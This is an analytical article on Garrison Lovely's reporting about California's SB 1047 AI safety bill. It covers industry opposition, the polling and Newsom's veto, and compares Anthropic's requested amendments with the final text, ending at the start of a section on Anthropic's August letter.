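# Garrison Lovely's reporting on Anthropic and the tech industry's fight against California's SB 1047

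## Who is Garrison Lovely, and what was SB 1047?

Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who writes about the economics and politics of artificial intelligence. In the summer and autumn of 2024 he covered SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Lovely argued that AI companies that had publicly called for regulation were resisting it in practice. He treats Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, differently from the other companies because it came closer to backing the bill than OpenAI, Google or Meta did, after asking for large changes to it.

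### Lovely and his articles

Garrison Lovely's author page at OR Books, his publisher, credits him with cover stories for The Nation and Jacobin, two left-wing American magazines, and says he was a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. He writes a newsletter called Obsolete, and in September 2026 OR Books published his book about the AI industry, also titled *Obsolete*. Jacobin's review, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), notes that Lovely approaches human obsolescence from the top down, as a problem of political economy, while other recent authors have started with workers.

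He was already writing in that way in January 2024, in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story on the debate over whether AI could cause human extinction. Two groups of critics were then at odds, one worried about harms AI was already doing and the other about extreme risks still to come. Lovely thought both had a much stronger opponent in the tech industry, and he returned to the point that August in Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. AI safety start-ups and nonprofits had received an estimated $144 million in 2022, he wrote, while AI lobbying in the United States came to roughly $94 million in the first three months of 2023 alone. The cover story ended by calling the matter "capitalism versus humanity". So he came to SB 1047 with a settled idea of who was on which side, which is useful to remember when reading him.

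By his own account he spent nearly three months reporting on the bill full time. His post *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047* has links to eleven articles, not counting the newsletter. These are the pieces that matter most here:

- 15 August, The Nation. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024) sets the companies' past calls for regulation against their response to this bill.
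- 16 August, Obsolete, cross-posted to two online boards, the EA Forum and LessWrong. Lovely adds news of fresh amendments and a first estimate of how much Anthropic had got.
- 28 August, The American Prospect. He reports on the wording of an opinion poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, and on tech money received by members of Congress who opposed the bill.
- 24 September, The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* (Lovely's own list has the 25th). The subject is support from film and television actors.
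- 30 September, Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024). Lovely calls this his most comprehensive article on the bill.
- 16 October, The Guardian. He asks why Newsom vetoed a bill that polled well. Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, later reposted the full text.

The other six include a TIME profile of the bill's author, a story in the SF Standard about AI company employees who signed a letter supporting the bill, and an article about the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, written with Shakeel Hashim for the newsletter Transformer. He also posted long threads on X, including a close reading of Anthropic's letter.

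Lovely marks only two of the eleven pieces as opinion, the Guardian piece and a New York Times essay on whistleblowers that barely discusses the bill, but the rest contain opinion too. The American Prospect article is the closest to plain reporting, because he obtained the full wording of a poll question when the Chamber had publicized only the result, and printed it so readers could judge it. The Nation article also has original reporting, including interviews with the bill's backers and messages from people inside the companies, but in it he accuses investors of having "brazenly lied". The Jacobin article argues for a position, starting with its headline. In the newsletter, he mixes news with his own guesses and says he is not a lawyer. The outlet's label is therefore a poor guide, and it is more useful to sort individual claims by whether a document or a named person supports them.

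The EA Forum is the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement about doing the most good with limited resources. Fortune (2024) described the movement as strongly focused on existential risk from AI. LessWrong is the discussion board of the related rationalist community, which has argued about the same risk for years. Many readers of the two forums had expected Anthropic, the large AI developer with the strongest reputation for safety, to welcome binding rules, so they saw its conduct over SB 1047 as a test of whether it deserved that reputation.

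### Who was behind the bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. In The Nation, Lovely presents him as friendly to the industry and quotes a Politico profile that called him "a business-friendly moderate, by San Francisco standards". Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped shape and promote it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) names them as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

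They were an odd mix. The first is the lobbying arm of a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Fortune reported that the nonprofit's money came from Open Philanthropy, a funder with well-known ties to effective altruism. Encode Justice is a youth organization founded by Sneha Revanur. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group with broader economic aims. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, credits that group with the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that Wiener included in the bill.

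### What the July 2024 version required

The bill went through many versions. The version relevant to Anthropic's first letter is the text of 3 July 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Most state AI laws deal with a system's outputs, such as deepfakes or discriminatory decisions. As Kohler (2024) points out in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, SB 1047 instead dealt mainly with how developers build and test a model.

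SB 1047 applied to "covered models", those whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth as many operations. A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

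SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". One main case was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The others were mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, caused either by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. The term also covered other harms of similar gravity, but excluded harm from information available elsewhere.

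Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for testing the model and preventing critical harm. The SSP had to describe specific tests and the results needed to pass them in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and it had to specify when the developer would shut the model down. A senior employee had to be responsible for carrying out the plan. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, noted that the bill did not mention private or non-profit use, which left it unclear what the restriction meant for models a company kept in-house.

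The plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The California Legislature defined the phrase only by saying that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Regulators, and eventually courts, would have had to decide how much assurance short of that was enough. This was the least predictable part of the bill for developers, since a developer could complete all the paperwork and still face an argument that its tests were too weak.

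The shutdown duty required a developer to be able to stop the training run, the model itself and all copies and modified versions under its control. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, the duty did not cover copies on other people's machines. The Assembly committee stated this explicitly to reassure open-source programmers.

The committee doubted that the original developer's plan could cover versions that other people made by fine-tuning, as the bill required up to a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. It cited leaked figures, which it warned might not be reliable, indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. An outsider could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction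 of the computing power needed to shift responsibility away from the original developer. The committee's remedy was to let a new state agency revise the computing thresholds from 2027, though the agency could not change the $100 million floor.

The agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have operated under a five-member board. It would have issued guidance, received each developer's plan and yearly certificate of compliance, published anonymized reports of safety incidents and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also have proposed jury instructions on how to compare a developer's plan with those of its peers. The bill required a senior officer at each developer to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury and, from 2028, an outside auditor to check compliance every year. Developers would not have had to wait for a permit, and the committee denied that the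 bill set up a licensing regime.

The bill also protected employees. A developer could not stop them from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They could report such a risk even if the model was too small to be covered, and even if nobody had broken a law. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers had the same rights.

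### When the state could have sued

Larkspur, a hypothetical company, plans a training run for March 2026. The run will need 2 × 10^26 operations and $150 million of computing power, so the bill covers the model. If the computing power cost $90 million, the bill would not cover the model, however capable it was. Larkspur secures its systems, builds a way to halt the run and writes its plan. One of the tests in the plan checks whether the model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The company sends the plan to the Frontier Model Division, trains the model, runs the tests, adds safeguards and releases the model. Within 30 days, its chief technology officer signs the first certificate. If someone steals the model, Larkspur must report the theft within 72 hours of learning about it.

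Now suppose Larkspur had started training without a plan. Under the July text, it would have been breaking the law from the first day. Even if nobody had been hurt, the Attorney General could have sued for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, here $15 million, and up to 30 percent, or $45 million, for a later violation. Anthropic called this kind of power "pre-harm enforcement". The Attorney General could also have sued if Larkspur had a plan but it seemed too weak to give reasonable assurance, though the state would then have had to win an argument about technical judgement.

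In most such cases, Larkspur would have faced only fines. A court could have ordered it to change, shut down or delete the model only if the model had already caused injury, property damage or theft, or was an imminent threat to public safety. If thieves were about to use the model to attack a power grid, the state could have sought such an order, but only for copies that Larkspur still controlled. If the attack went ahead and did $600 million in damage, the state could have sought damages as well as a fine. It would still have had to show that Larkspur had failed in one of its duties, because the disaster alone was not a violation.

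### From introduction to veto

Bustamante's piece in a European legal bulletin and Tech Policy Press's legislation tracker give the same final votes. Lovely's piece in The American Prospect gives the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, which was an initial count from earlier the same day.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32 to 1 |
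| 18 June | The Assembly privacy committee hears it |
| 3 July | Amendments produce the version described above |
| 15 August | Wiener amends it again after industry advice, dropping the Frontier Model Division and narrowing penalties before harm |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48 to 16 |
| 29 August | The Senate approves the amended bill, 30 to 9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

Gluck (2024) reported the veto that same evening in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The legislature could override it, but as Lovely had written in Obsolete six weeks earlier, it had not overridden a governor since 1979, and the bill's supporters did not expect it to do so this time.

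## How did Lovely say the industry fought the bill, and does his account hold up?

In The Nation, Lovely argued that AI executives supported regulation until legislators tried to impose it. They had publicly warned that the technology could end in catastrophe, and he quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on the prospect of "lights out for all of us". When faced with a specific bill, the companies and their trade groups said that it was too soon to regulate, or that they wanted regulation but not this bill.

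Lovely thinks the industry's real reason for opposing the bill was liability. After the veto, he wrote in Jacobin that the industry does not want to pay for harms its models cause. He thinks insiders cannot say so openly, so they make other arguments, often against versions of the bill that do not exist. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a similar explanation in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, calling liability "alien to tech". This kind of explanation is hard to refute, because any argument an opponent makes can count as cover for the real one. But readers can check what each company said, whether its claims matched the bill, and who had money at stake.

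### Liability and regulatory capture

Some critics suspected that the big AI companies wanted regulation so they could shape it to their own advantage, which economists call regulatory capture. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that many people were suspicious when Altman asked Congress for regulation in May 2023. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) pointed out to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, that Altman had recommended licensing.

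Lovely replied in Obsolete that licensing might favour established companies, but that no company wants more liability. Licensing can delay new rivals while they wait for permission, whereas liability falls on whoever builds the dangerous model, most likely one of the largest companies. This is a good argument about motive, since companies that expected SB 1047 to protect them from competition probably would not have spent the summer fighting it.

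It is weaker as an argument about effects. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley says that Google can set up compliance systems much more easily than a start-up. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly that if only a few major firms have to comply, those firms may gain influence over the regulators. The $100 million threshold resolves most of Lemley's concern, because a start-up that can pay for such a training run can also pay for safety tests. It does not resolve Lofgren and Eshoo's, because it is the reason so few firms would have had to comply.

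Lovely also thought the fight supported the view in his January cover story that critics of AI's present harms and people worried about its extreme risks share an opponent. He noted that people worried about extreme risks had helped write SB 1047 and that the industry fought it, even though some critics of present harms had accused companies of promoting talk of extinction to distract from the harm they do now. Wiener partly supported Lovely's view, writing that several of the bill's corporate opponents also opposed other California bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms. But Lovely also noted that many opponents of SB 1047 had praised bills about immediate harms. Lofgren used those harms as an argument against SB 1047, so the two causes did sometimes compete.

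### What the companies said

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. Meta wrote that it would deter innovation and discourage the release of open models like its own Llama. OpenAI took no public position until mid-August, when it opposed the bill, saying that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, though Anthropic itself was asking for amendments. But Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill on 26 August.

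Lovely's charge of inconsistency fits OpenAI best. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* lists Altman among those who had signed a public warning about existential risk from AI. He had also asked for licensing, which SB 1047 did not require. OpenAI could fairly reply that he had asked Congress, not a state. The charge fits Meta less well, because its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had dismissed the talk of extinction.

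The companies' own promises are better evidence. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* points out that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks they found. SB 1047 would have made this compulsory. A researcher at a leading company told Lovely that the bill's conditions "really aren't that bad". If so, the companies probably objected mainly to enforcement, which is close to what Lovely says.

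### Were Andreessen Horowitz's claims lies?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against the bill. Its founders and partners made their case in open letters, the Financial Times and Fortune, and it hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Governor Newsom. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, hired its first California lobbyist, who also had ties to the governor. Both firms said they were defending "little tech", but Lovely points out that they also owned stakes in OpenAI.

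According to a16z, developers would have to "certify that their AI models cannot be used to cause harm". The July text required only "reasonable assurance", not certainty. It ruled out the duty a16z described, though the standard was vague and developers had reason to worry about signing a certificate under penalty of perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) counts this kind of claim as a misrepresentation, and says it probably helped persuade legislators to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in August. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) was still telling Newsom that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees".

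The claim about open-source AI is harder to judge. Opponents said the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would destroy open-source development, since a developer cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Lovely answered that Wiener never meant the requirement to cover such models and had amended the bill to make that clear. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized a "full shutdown" as stopping three things:

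- the training of a covered model
- a covered model
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

"Derivatives" included unmodified copies, so the third item suggests that downloaded copies were exempt. The second item has no such limit, so read literally, it required the developer to be able to stop the model wherever it was running. Brookings therefore calls the matter "more ambiguous". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), has "a covered model controlled by a developer" instead. The committee and Wiener had both said the earlier wording was clear, but legislators changed it anyway. Opponents who made the claim before the change were probably wrong about what the bill meant, but they had some basis in the text.

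The same is true of a smaller dispute. Brookings criticizes a16z for saying that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The July text set a computing threshold for fine-tuning but no minimum cost, and the final version added a $10 million minimum. The computing threshold would have excluded small firms anyway. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the 3 × 10^25 at which the bill covered fine-tuning would cost about $30 million.

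Lovely wrote that a16z's founders and partners had "brazenly lied". He shows that the certification claim was false and that other claims were exaggerated, but lying requires knowing that a statement is false, and he has no document or witness showing what anyone at the firm believed. The best evidence of lying is that Wiener had publicly corrected a16z and Y Combinator, and a16z replied, so it had at least seen his objections. The newsletter Transformer also wrote of "outright lies", though Lovely had co-written an article about the firm for it. It is fair to say that a16z misrepresented the bill, but the evidence doesn't show that its founders and partners lied.

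The bill's supporters made mistakes too. In his public letter to the two firms, as Goldman quotes it, Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Under the early July text, the state could have sought fines before any harm occurred. If every false statement about the bill counted as a lie, Wiener's would too.

### Li, the members of Congress and the money

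Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict, "devastate the open-source community" through the kill switch, and cripple academic research. She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but said that more public investment could push them over it. A university would have to spend more than $100 million on a training run for that to happen.

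Lovely objected that Li was repeating a16z's talking points without telling readers that the firm had invested in her start-up, World Labs. He is right about the omission, and readers should have known about the investment. Fortune's author note describes her only as a computer scientist, and Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that World Labs had raised $230 million. But the investment does not show that a16z influenced the article or that Li did not believe what she wrote, so Lovely's word "parroting" goes further than his evidence.

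On 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Lofgren organized the letter, and the other signers included Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Lovely called it industry talking points under a congressional letterhead, and later wrote that an a16z partner had been the first to publish it. He also added up career donations to these three members from their top 20 contributors, using data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. In The American Prospect, he reported a total of $4.2 million, with $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors and $1.5 million from software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill. Google, where Lofgren's daughter works on the legal team, was the largest source, at nearly $1 million.

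These figures include donations from employees, some of whom may have supported the bill. They also cover whole careers, so most of the money had nothing to do with SB 1047. The total is nearly half of what the three received from their top 20 contributors, not half of all their donations. Lovely explained in The American Prospect that he had counted employees' gifts, but in The Guardian he wrote only of "more than $4m in political contributions from the industry". Representatives of Silicon Valley will receive a lot of money from people who work in tech whatever they think of a particular bill. The donations are a reason to read their arguments sceptically, but not to dismiss them without an answer.

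Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill the next day. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes her calling it "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Lovely thought her statement probably doomed the bill. He reported that in 2023 her household had owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Her spokesperson told him that she owned no stocks herself and had no part in the transactions. Lovely also mentioned speculation that Pelosi wanted to keep Wiener from running for her seat, which her daughter might seek. He had no direct evidence that the investments or the race for her seat affected her decision.

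### The opponents' best case

Several objections do not depend on misreading the bill. One is that the state should regulate what people do with AI, not how companies build it. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) accepted that the amendments were made in good faith but said they could not fix this basic flaw. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, told Goldman that he would prefer laws on autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams. The usual reply is that once a model can help someone make a biological weapon, punishing the user may come too late.

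Liability for modified models was a more serious problem. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer could run all the proper tests and still be liable if someone else changed the model and caused harm. The bill's final text excluded harms that the developer's work had not materially enabled, but it also required reasonable care over what modified versions might do. Brookings notes that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model at all was unreasonable. Brookings adds that existing negligence law might lead to the same result without SB 1047. Even so, a company like Meta had good reason to think that the bill would make open release riskier. Mozilla also fits poorly into Lovely's description of the fight as AI's capitalists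 against civil society, workers and the public.

Lofgren's main objection was that safety science was too immature. In a letter of 7 August, she wrote that the bill relied on guidance that "does not yet exist" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had published a detailed draft, though he admitted it was not final. He thought waiting for complete clarity would mean never legislating. Lovely added that companies urged caution about regulation while racing to build more powerful systems. Both points are good reasons to act early, but neither helps a developer work out which tests would satisfy a court.

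Many opponents also preferred a federal law. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that if California restricted an open model, someone could release it in another state and Californians could still download it. Wiener said he too preferred a federal law but did not expect one, because Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation for decades. He told Lovely that telecom companies had made the same argument against his net neutrality bill while helping to block action in Congress. Republicans had also promised to stop meaningful federal AI regulation, so in 2024 the realistic alternative to a state law was probably no law.

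### The polls and the veto

In The Guardian, Lovely wrote that the bill was "really popular". He said that six statewide polls that gave arguments for and against it had found strong majorities in favour, and that support had risen over time. He acknowledged that sympathetic groups had commissioned or conducted these polls. The table shows the statewide results he reported in The Guardian and The American Prospect.

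| Date in 2024 | Who ran or commissioned the poll | Support |
|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill | 77% |
| July | AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation | 59% |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | 65% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | 28%, with 46% opposed |
| Late August | AI Policy Institute | 70% |
| September | A sympathetic pollster working with an opponent | 62% |

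The wording of the polls affected their results. The Chamber warned in its question that small start-ups would pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, although the bill did not cover them. In its opening question, the AI Policy Institute described safety tests and liability for companies that failed to take precautions, without mentioning costs. That question was fairer than the Chamber's, but it also made the bill sound attractive. The 62 percent figure, still a clear majority, is the most useful because an opponent helped test the arguments against the bill. Support rose across the AI Policy Institute's three polls, but the full set of results does not show a steady increase.

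According to Gluck, Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* quotes his warning that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not base his veto on public opinion or insist on a federal law, and he said a California-only approach might be appropriate.

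Lovely did not believe Newsom's explanation. He thought Newsom vetoed the bill because of industry pressure and had put Silicon Valley ahead of the voters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, gave a reason to doubt the official explanation too, which was that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a broader bill. But he allowed that Newsom might have worried about the effect on industry and innovation, which is different from giving in to lobbyists.

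Later events support the doubts about Newsom's stated reason. After the veto he convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, to put its recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", but it too focused on large developers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (signing message cited in Matsui, 2025). So he accepted a law focused on the biggest companies when it required less of them. This suggests the burden on companies mattered more to him in 2024 than the bill's failure to cover smaller models, though it does not show whether lobbying or his own judgement led him to that view.

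## What did Anthropic ask for, what did it get, and what did Lovely make of it?

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would if legislators made a list of changes. California lobbyists call this position "support if amended", and no other major AI company took it. The commitment was narrower than the name suggests, because Anthropic promised its support only if legislators accepted every change. If they accepted only some, it "may or may not support the bill".

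### The July letter

Anthropic agreed with the bill's sponsors about the problem. It wrote that most current models could not yet cause a catastrophe, that models in the near future probably could, and that private companies did not have enough incentive to manage the risk well. It also liked the idea of a mandatory safety and security protocol, since it already had a similar plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had applied the policy to two major product launches and thought the work was a reasonable burden for any company that could afford a $100 million training run.

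The disagreement was over who should decide whether a plan is good enough. Under the July bill, the state could sue over a weak plan before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic thought the state was likely to misjudge plans, and cited its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first launch still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic called such plans "wet clay" and warned that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor practices. It also objected that the proposed Frontier Model Division would have a vague mandate and no first-hand experience of building frontier models.

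Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence instead. A developer spending more than $100 million on a model would have to publish a plan, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would check only that companies published their plans and told the truth about following them. If a catastrophe occurred and flaws in the plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability even if somebody else had misused the model.

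That last part needs a justification, because courts do not normally blame a manufacturer for what a criminal does with its product. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. The laptop's maker has no realistic way to prevent this, but a developer can train an AI model to refuse. Although Anthropic would itself have been liable, it conceded that developers have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

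Anthropic described the enforcement it would keep in two slightly different ways. Its summary mentions only honesty and transparency. Its detailed list of amendments also lets the state act when there is an imminent, catastrophic risk to the public, or when a company fails to implement its plan, however good the plan is. Anthropic did not specify whether the state could respond with fines, court orders or both.

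### What the legislature accepted

Wiener's 15 August amendments adopted many of these requests. The table compares all fifteen with the bill that the California Legislature passed two weeks later.

| Anthropic's request | What the final bill does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main: before harm, enforce only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Requires harm or imminent risk for fines, but allows court orders for any violation and still prescribes what a plan must cover | Partly met |
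| Main: make the quality of the plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Lists it among four relevant factors | Met |
| Main: abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Abolishes the division, but has the agency issue safety guidance and binding audit rules, subject to a nine-member board | Partly met |
| Main: drop uniform pricing for computing power and AI models | Drops it | Met |
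| Main: drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Keeps them | Not met |
| Main: limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the plan | Still protects reports of any unreasonable risk of critical harm | Not met |
| Minor: expect less precise and reproducible testing procedures | No longer requires specific tests in the plan, but requires reproducible records of them before release | Partly met |
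| Minor: fix wording that might block outside testing | Exempts use of a model for "reasonable evaluation" | Met |
| Minor: remove perjury and criminal penalties | Removes them | Met |
| Minor: exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete the catch-all for other grave harms | Does neither, though a developer's duties give way where they strictly conflict with a federal contract | Not met |
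| Minor: have developers publish a redacted plan and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the division | Requires publication, a longer retention period and a copy for the Attorney General | Met |
| Minor: remove whistleblower duties for contractors | Still bars contractors from silencing staff, but lets them use the developer's reporting system | Partly met |
| Minor: treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Adds the $10 million minimum but not the 10% test | Partly met |
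| Minor: replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | No longer names deletion as a remedy, but does not mention secure storage | Partly met |
| Minor: allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report safety incidents | Keeps 72 hours | Not met |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The publication request could count as partly met, because the Attorney General can demand the unredacted plan. The fine-tuning result depends on the cost of the model. For a $100 million model, Anthropic's rule and the final bill give the same $10 million minimum, but for a $1 billion model, Anthropic's minimum would have been $100 million.

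The enforcement request is the hardest to rate, because legislators went beyond it on fines but moved away from it on court orders. Anthropic had accepted that the state could act immediately against a company with no plan, but the final bill would not have let the state fine such a company until there was harm or an imminent risk. In July, the Legislature had limited court orders to models that had already done harm or posed an imminent threat, but the final bill dropped that condition.

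### A careless plan and no accident

Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical company with a $150 million training run in 2026, writes a careless plan, files or publishes it as the law requires, and follows it exactly. The plan's only test for help with biological weapons is a short quiz with a pass mark so low that no model could fail. Larkspur has released the model, and nobody has been hurt.

Under the July bill, the Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to $15 million, but no court could have ordered Larkspur to write a better test or withdraw the model.

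Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could not have acted at this stage, because Larkspur has a plan, follows it and is honest about it, and may choose its own tests. If a terrorist later used the model to make a weapon, the quiz would count against Larkspur in court. Anthropic was relying on that prospect to make companies like Larkspur write better tests.

Under the final bill, the Attorney General could not have fined Larkspur but could have asked a court to make it take reasonable care, for example by testing the model properly. This would have been difficult because, as Nathan Calvin pointed out in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, existing California law allows such an order only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and so had reason to present the power as modest, but the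 limit would have applied regardless. Larkspur would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the report, so the public might have learned about the quiz even if the state never sued.

For a careless company that had been lucky so far, the August amendments replaced a possible fine with a possible court order. The order is a weaker threat financially, but $15 million is not much to a company that has just spent ten times that on computing power, and an order to fix the test would do more for public safety than a fine.

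### Lovely's first reading

In The Nation, Lovely called Anthropic's position "the nearest thing to industry support", but some of his reporting on it was less flattering. A researcher at a leading AI company told him that safety colleagues there seemed broadly supportive of SB 1047 and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". This is one unnamed person's impression of their colleagues, so it shows that some safety staff were unhappy but not how many. Wiener was more positive, telling Lovely that his team liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals, though he was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement entirely.

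Lovely also pointed out that Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and that California should wait for national standards. Anthropic did not make that argument in its July letter. Companies often belong to trade groups they partly disagree with, and Lovely does not report that Anthropic helped form TechNet's position or tried to change it. Anthropic's membership is not evidence that its conditional offer to support the bill was insincere.

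Lovely also raised the question of whether investors had influenced Anthropic. The company had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon, and he quoted its policy chief, Jack Clark, who had told Vox that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". Anthropic's request to drop identity checks on cloud customers fits this suspicion best, since Google and Amazon sell cloud computing and would have had to carry out the checks. Anthropic said it wanted them dropped because they duplicated federal requirements. Neither Lovely's article nor the letter shows that an investor asked for the change.

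A day later, after the amendments were announced, he wrote in Obsolete that Anthropic "appears to have gotten most of the changes they requested". He thought its biggest request, to remove pre-harm enforcement, had been "mostly met". He was working from summaries because the amended text was not yet available. He also slightly overstated the request, since Anthropic had wanted to keep some enforcement before harm. But he noticed that one amendment had widened the Attorney General's power to seek court orders.

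Lovely then conceded that the change to enforcement probably sounded more damaging than it was, which helps Anthropic's case. He was following Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, who expected that in practice "fancy lawyers will scare most companies into complying". This is a guess, but the final text gives it some support, because a company's lawyers would still have had to consider court orders, yearly audits and a compliance statement signed by a senior officer. It is less convincing for a company willing to risk not complying, which the July fines could have reached.

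### Cohen's criticisms

Cohen was harsher about the letter itself. Anthropic had written that deterrence should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". Cohen found this "jaw-dropping", according to Obsolete. Anthropic was trying to win over the bill's opponents, and its proposal would have made the sceptics liable if they turned out to be wrong. But a catastrophe would mostly have harmed other people, and a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth. Deterrence also works worst on these developers, because a company that thinks a catastrophe is impossible does not expect to be sued over one.

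Cohen wrote that even if Anthropic did everything safely, this would solve nothing unless other developers were safe as well. He said he would be "devastated" if Anthropic still opposed the bill after the amendments.

Lovely also passed on Cohen's list of the main things Anthropic had asked for and not got: weaker whistleblower protection, no identity checks on cloud customers, and optional auditors. The first two requests are in the July letter, and the final bill includes neither. None of the letter's fifteen requests mentions audits, so it does not support the third claim as Lovely reported it. Anthropic may have raised audits in private, or Cohen may have inferred the request from the company's general objection to the state judging the contents of a plan. That inference would have been reasonable, since Anthropic did complain about audits later.

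The legislature made the audit rules stricter. The final bill moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026, replaced guidance for auditors with binding rules, and added penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented what they found.

### The August letter

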